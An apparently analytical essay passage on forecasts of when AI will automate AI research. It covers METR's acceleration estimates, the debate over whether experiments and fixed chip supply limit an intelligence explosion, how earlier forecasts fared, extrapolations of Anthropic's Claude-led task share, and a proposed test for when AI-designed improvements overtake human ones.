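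METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. All six forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The six also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

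They extrapolated in several ways. Simple trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from the same METR estimate or from Anthropic's own figures. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their forecasts, and METR could not publish most of its key evidence.

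Others drew similar conclusions. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra, whose biological anchors supplied the estimate of evolution's computation, now works at METR and did not take part in the Anthropic study. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down.

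The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will automate AI research before it can do all white-collar work. If the automated researchers redesigned their successors in that interval, the generative route would reach human level first under the components rule. But an AI that is superhuman at AI research would already be close to human level, and the forecast doesn't cover whether people or automated methods will have designed it.

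### Whether experiments limit the gain

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo and Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

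Erdil's dates have moved too. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected that automating everything people can do remotely would take about 30 years. If he means roughly the same thing by full automation, his date has become about 15 years earlier in a year and a half.

Erdil thinks their main disagreement is about what happens when AI does the research but the supply of chips stays fixed. Better AI would use those chips more efficiently, which would speed up research and produce still better AI. The research organisation Forethought has argued that this loop could continue for a long time before it gradually stops.

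Its argument depends on a quantity usually called *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research effort each month. Then each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, ten doublings take about 20 months and make the software a thousand times more efficient. If *r* is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the same ten take more than 500 years. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on whether *r* is above 1, and for how long it stays there as the easy improvements run out.

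The calculation treats research effort as only thinking, but researchers also have to wait for experiments. If a share *q* of research time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinkers can speed up research by at most a factor of 1/*q*. If *q* is one half, research can go at most twice as fast. OpenAI lists computation among the limits on its own research and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

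One reply is that experiments could come to need less computation. If an algorithm reaches the same error with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Better researchers also waste fewer tests, and at least one human contestant in the speedrun needed far less computation than the agents did.

Both replies have weaknesses. A laboratory that halves the computation it needs will usually use the saving to train a larger model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements bring their full benefit only at large scale. The most important tests may therefore keep growing along with the models. The argument from judgment relies on an ability that current systems seem to lack.

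According to Mowshowitz, METR's team found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic and no strong diminishing returns. This is evidence against a tight limit there now. It can't show that the loop would continue for ten doublings, because no laboratory has tried to run it without human researchers, and Anthropic's supply of chips has not been held constant.

Without such a test, Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence that experiments won't stop the loop, though he doesn't claim to know that they will. He adds that a fixed amount of real-world data might also limit progress. Kokotajlo expects AI's current weaknesses, including how much data it needs, to disappear quickly once research is automated. That would require the automated researchers to find something like the principle Sutskever thinks is missing.

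People may be a bottleneck too. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He points out that software companies have already had AI write nearly all their code without a huge increase in better software. He also worries that researchers who use the same models will end up with the same ideas. Prime Intellect's runs give this worry some support, because almost every model it tested found much the same improvements.

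By contrast, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who devised the Gödel machine, told Schlak that the leap will begin when AI can act in the physical world as well as a person and robots can build more robots. The whole dispute depends on the supply of chips being fixed. Machines that built chip factories would remove that limit, though presumably not by 2027.

### How earlier forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

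Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the actual outcomes. The first three rows of the table come from that comparison, and the rest come from Todd.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
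| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

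Todd's August 2025 FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the survey's median for the end of 2025, so the size of the error depends a good deal on who made the forecast. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years before that median date.

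Todd blames two mistakes of his own. He wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, METR's estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, though this was very uncertain (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative.

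The bold forecasts were closer, though at first they overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75%. By November, the speed-up that METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

This record is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. It is less useful for judging forecasts about automated design, because nearly all the scored questions were about tests with known answers, where AI has improved fastest. People also correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now. If OpenAI's March 2028 target slips by up to three times the original wait, as company leaders' shorter predictions have, the automated researcher could arrive as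 late as January 2033.

### What the 26% figure can and can't predict

Anthropic's figures for work led by Claude, less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, invite an extrapolation. A share can't rise above 100%, and new methods often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Forecasters therefore often convert a share *p* into log-odds,

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and assume that this number rises steadily. At 1% the log-odds are −4.60, and at 26% they are −1.05. The gain over six months is 3.55, or about 0.59 a month. Half is at zero, so the remaining 1.05 would take 1.8 months, and Claude would have been leading most of Anthropic's AI research by October 2026. On the same trend it would lead 90% by about the end of January 2027.

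Two points fit any number of curves, and the table shows how much the choice matters.

| Assumption | Time from August 2026 until the share passes half |
|---|---|
| Steady rise in log-odds from 1% | 1.8 months |
| Steady rise in log-odds from 0.1% | 1.1 months |
| Steady rise in log-odds, with Claude really leading only half as much (0.5%, then 13%) | 3.4 months |
| Steady rise in percentage points | 5.8 months |
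| A curve that levels off at 40% | Never |

A large error in Anthropic's ratings would delay the crossing by only a couple of months, but if the curve levels off, the crossing might never happen. The two data points don't rule that out, and some levelling off is plausible because people will presumably hand over the easiest tasks first. The list of tasks may also bias the trend. IT之家 reports that Anthropic took the list from July 2026 records, so it would omit kinds of work that had disappeared since February.

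The meaning of "led" is a bigger problem, because Claude can lead a task without contributing its central idea. Narayanan warns against reading Anthropic's chart as a sign of faster progress or of recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the same chart to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, which requires some assumption about how the share of tasks Claude leads translates into research ability.

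The extrapolation is easy to check. Another figure from Anthropic, measured in the same way, would show whether Claude passed half in the autumn, but not who is coming up with the ideas.

### A test for the crossing

To forecast when automated design will overtake hand design, people need to agree on what would count as overtaking. A workable test could compare each laboratory's new flagship model with the one before it. Assessors would list the changes that the laboratory kept in the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. They would then check whether a person or an AI system first proposed each change, using records made before anyone knew that it worked.

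The laboratory would then train two versions of the old model at reduced scale, one with only the changes that people proposed and one with only those that AI systems proposed. Let *f*ₕ and *f*ₐ be the factors by which each set of changes reduces the computation needed to match the old model on tests that no designer, human or machine, has seen. The automated share of the improvement is

ln *f*ₐ/(ln *f*ₐ + ln *f*ₕ)

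The automated share is calculated with logarithms because gains multiply. If the AI systems' changes cut the computation needed 1.6-fold and people's changes cut it 1.4-fold, the automated share is 58%. Testing each set of changes together avoids counting overlapping gains twice. In Gundlach's study, such double counting made the separate gains look almost three times too large. Automated design would count as having overtaken hand design once its share stayed above half for two flagship models in a row at two competing laboratories. Requiring two models and two laboratories guards against a lucky result or one laboratory's unusual practices.

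This version follows the components rule, so an agent would get credit for a technique it took from a published paper. That seems fair, because people borrow too, and the human contestants in the speedrun made their largest gains with imported ideas. Someone who cares more about where ideas come from could exclude borrowed changes from both sets, which would probably give a later date.

Assessors should also calculate the share separately for each of Clune's three pillars. DeepSeek's agents already write many of its coding tasks, so automated methods may overtake manual ones in training environments years before they do in architectures. Because the test uses smaller versions of the models, it would miss changes that help only in the biggest ones. Training the two sets at several sizes would reduce this problem but take more compute.

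Outsiders couldn't run the test without a laboratory's private records. Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could publish the share without describing any of the changes, much as METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration without most of the evidence. Forecasters could then predict the year of the crossing, and others could later check their predictions.
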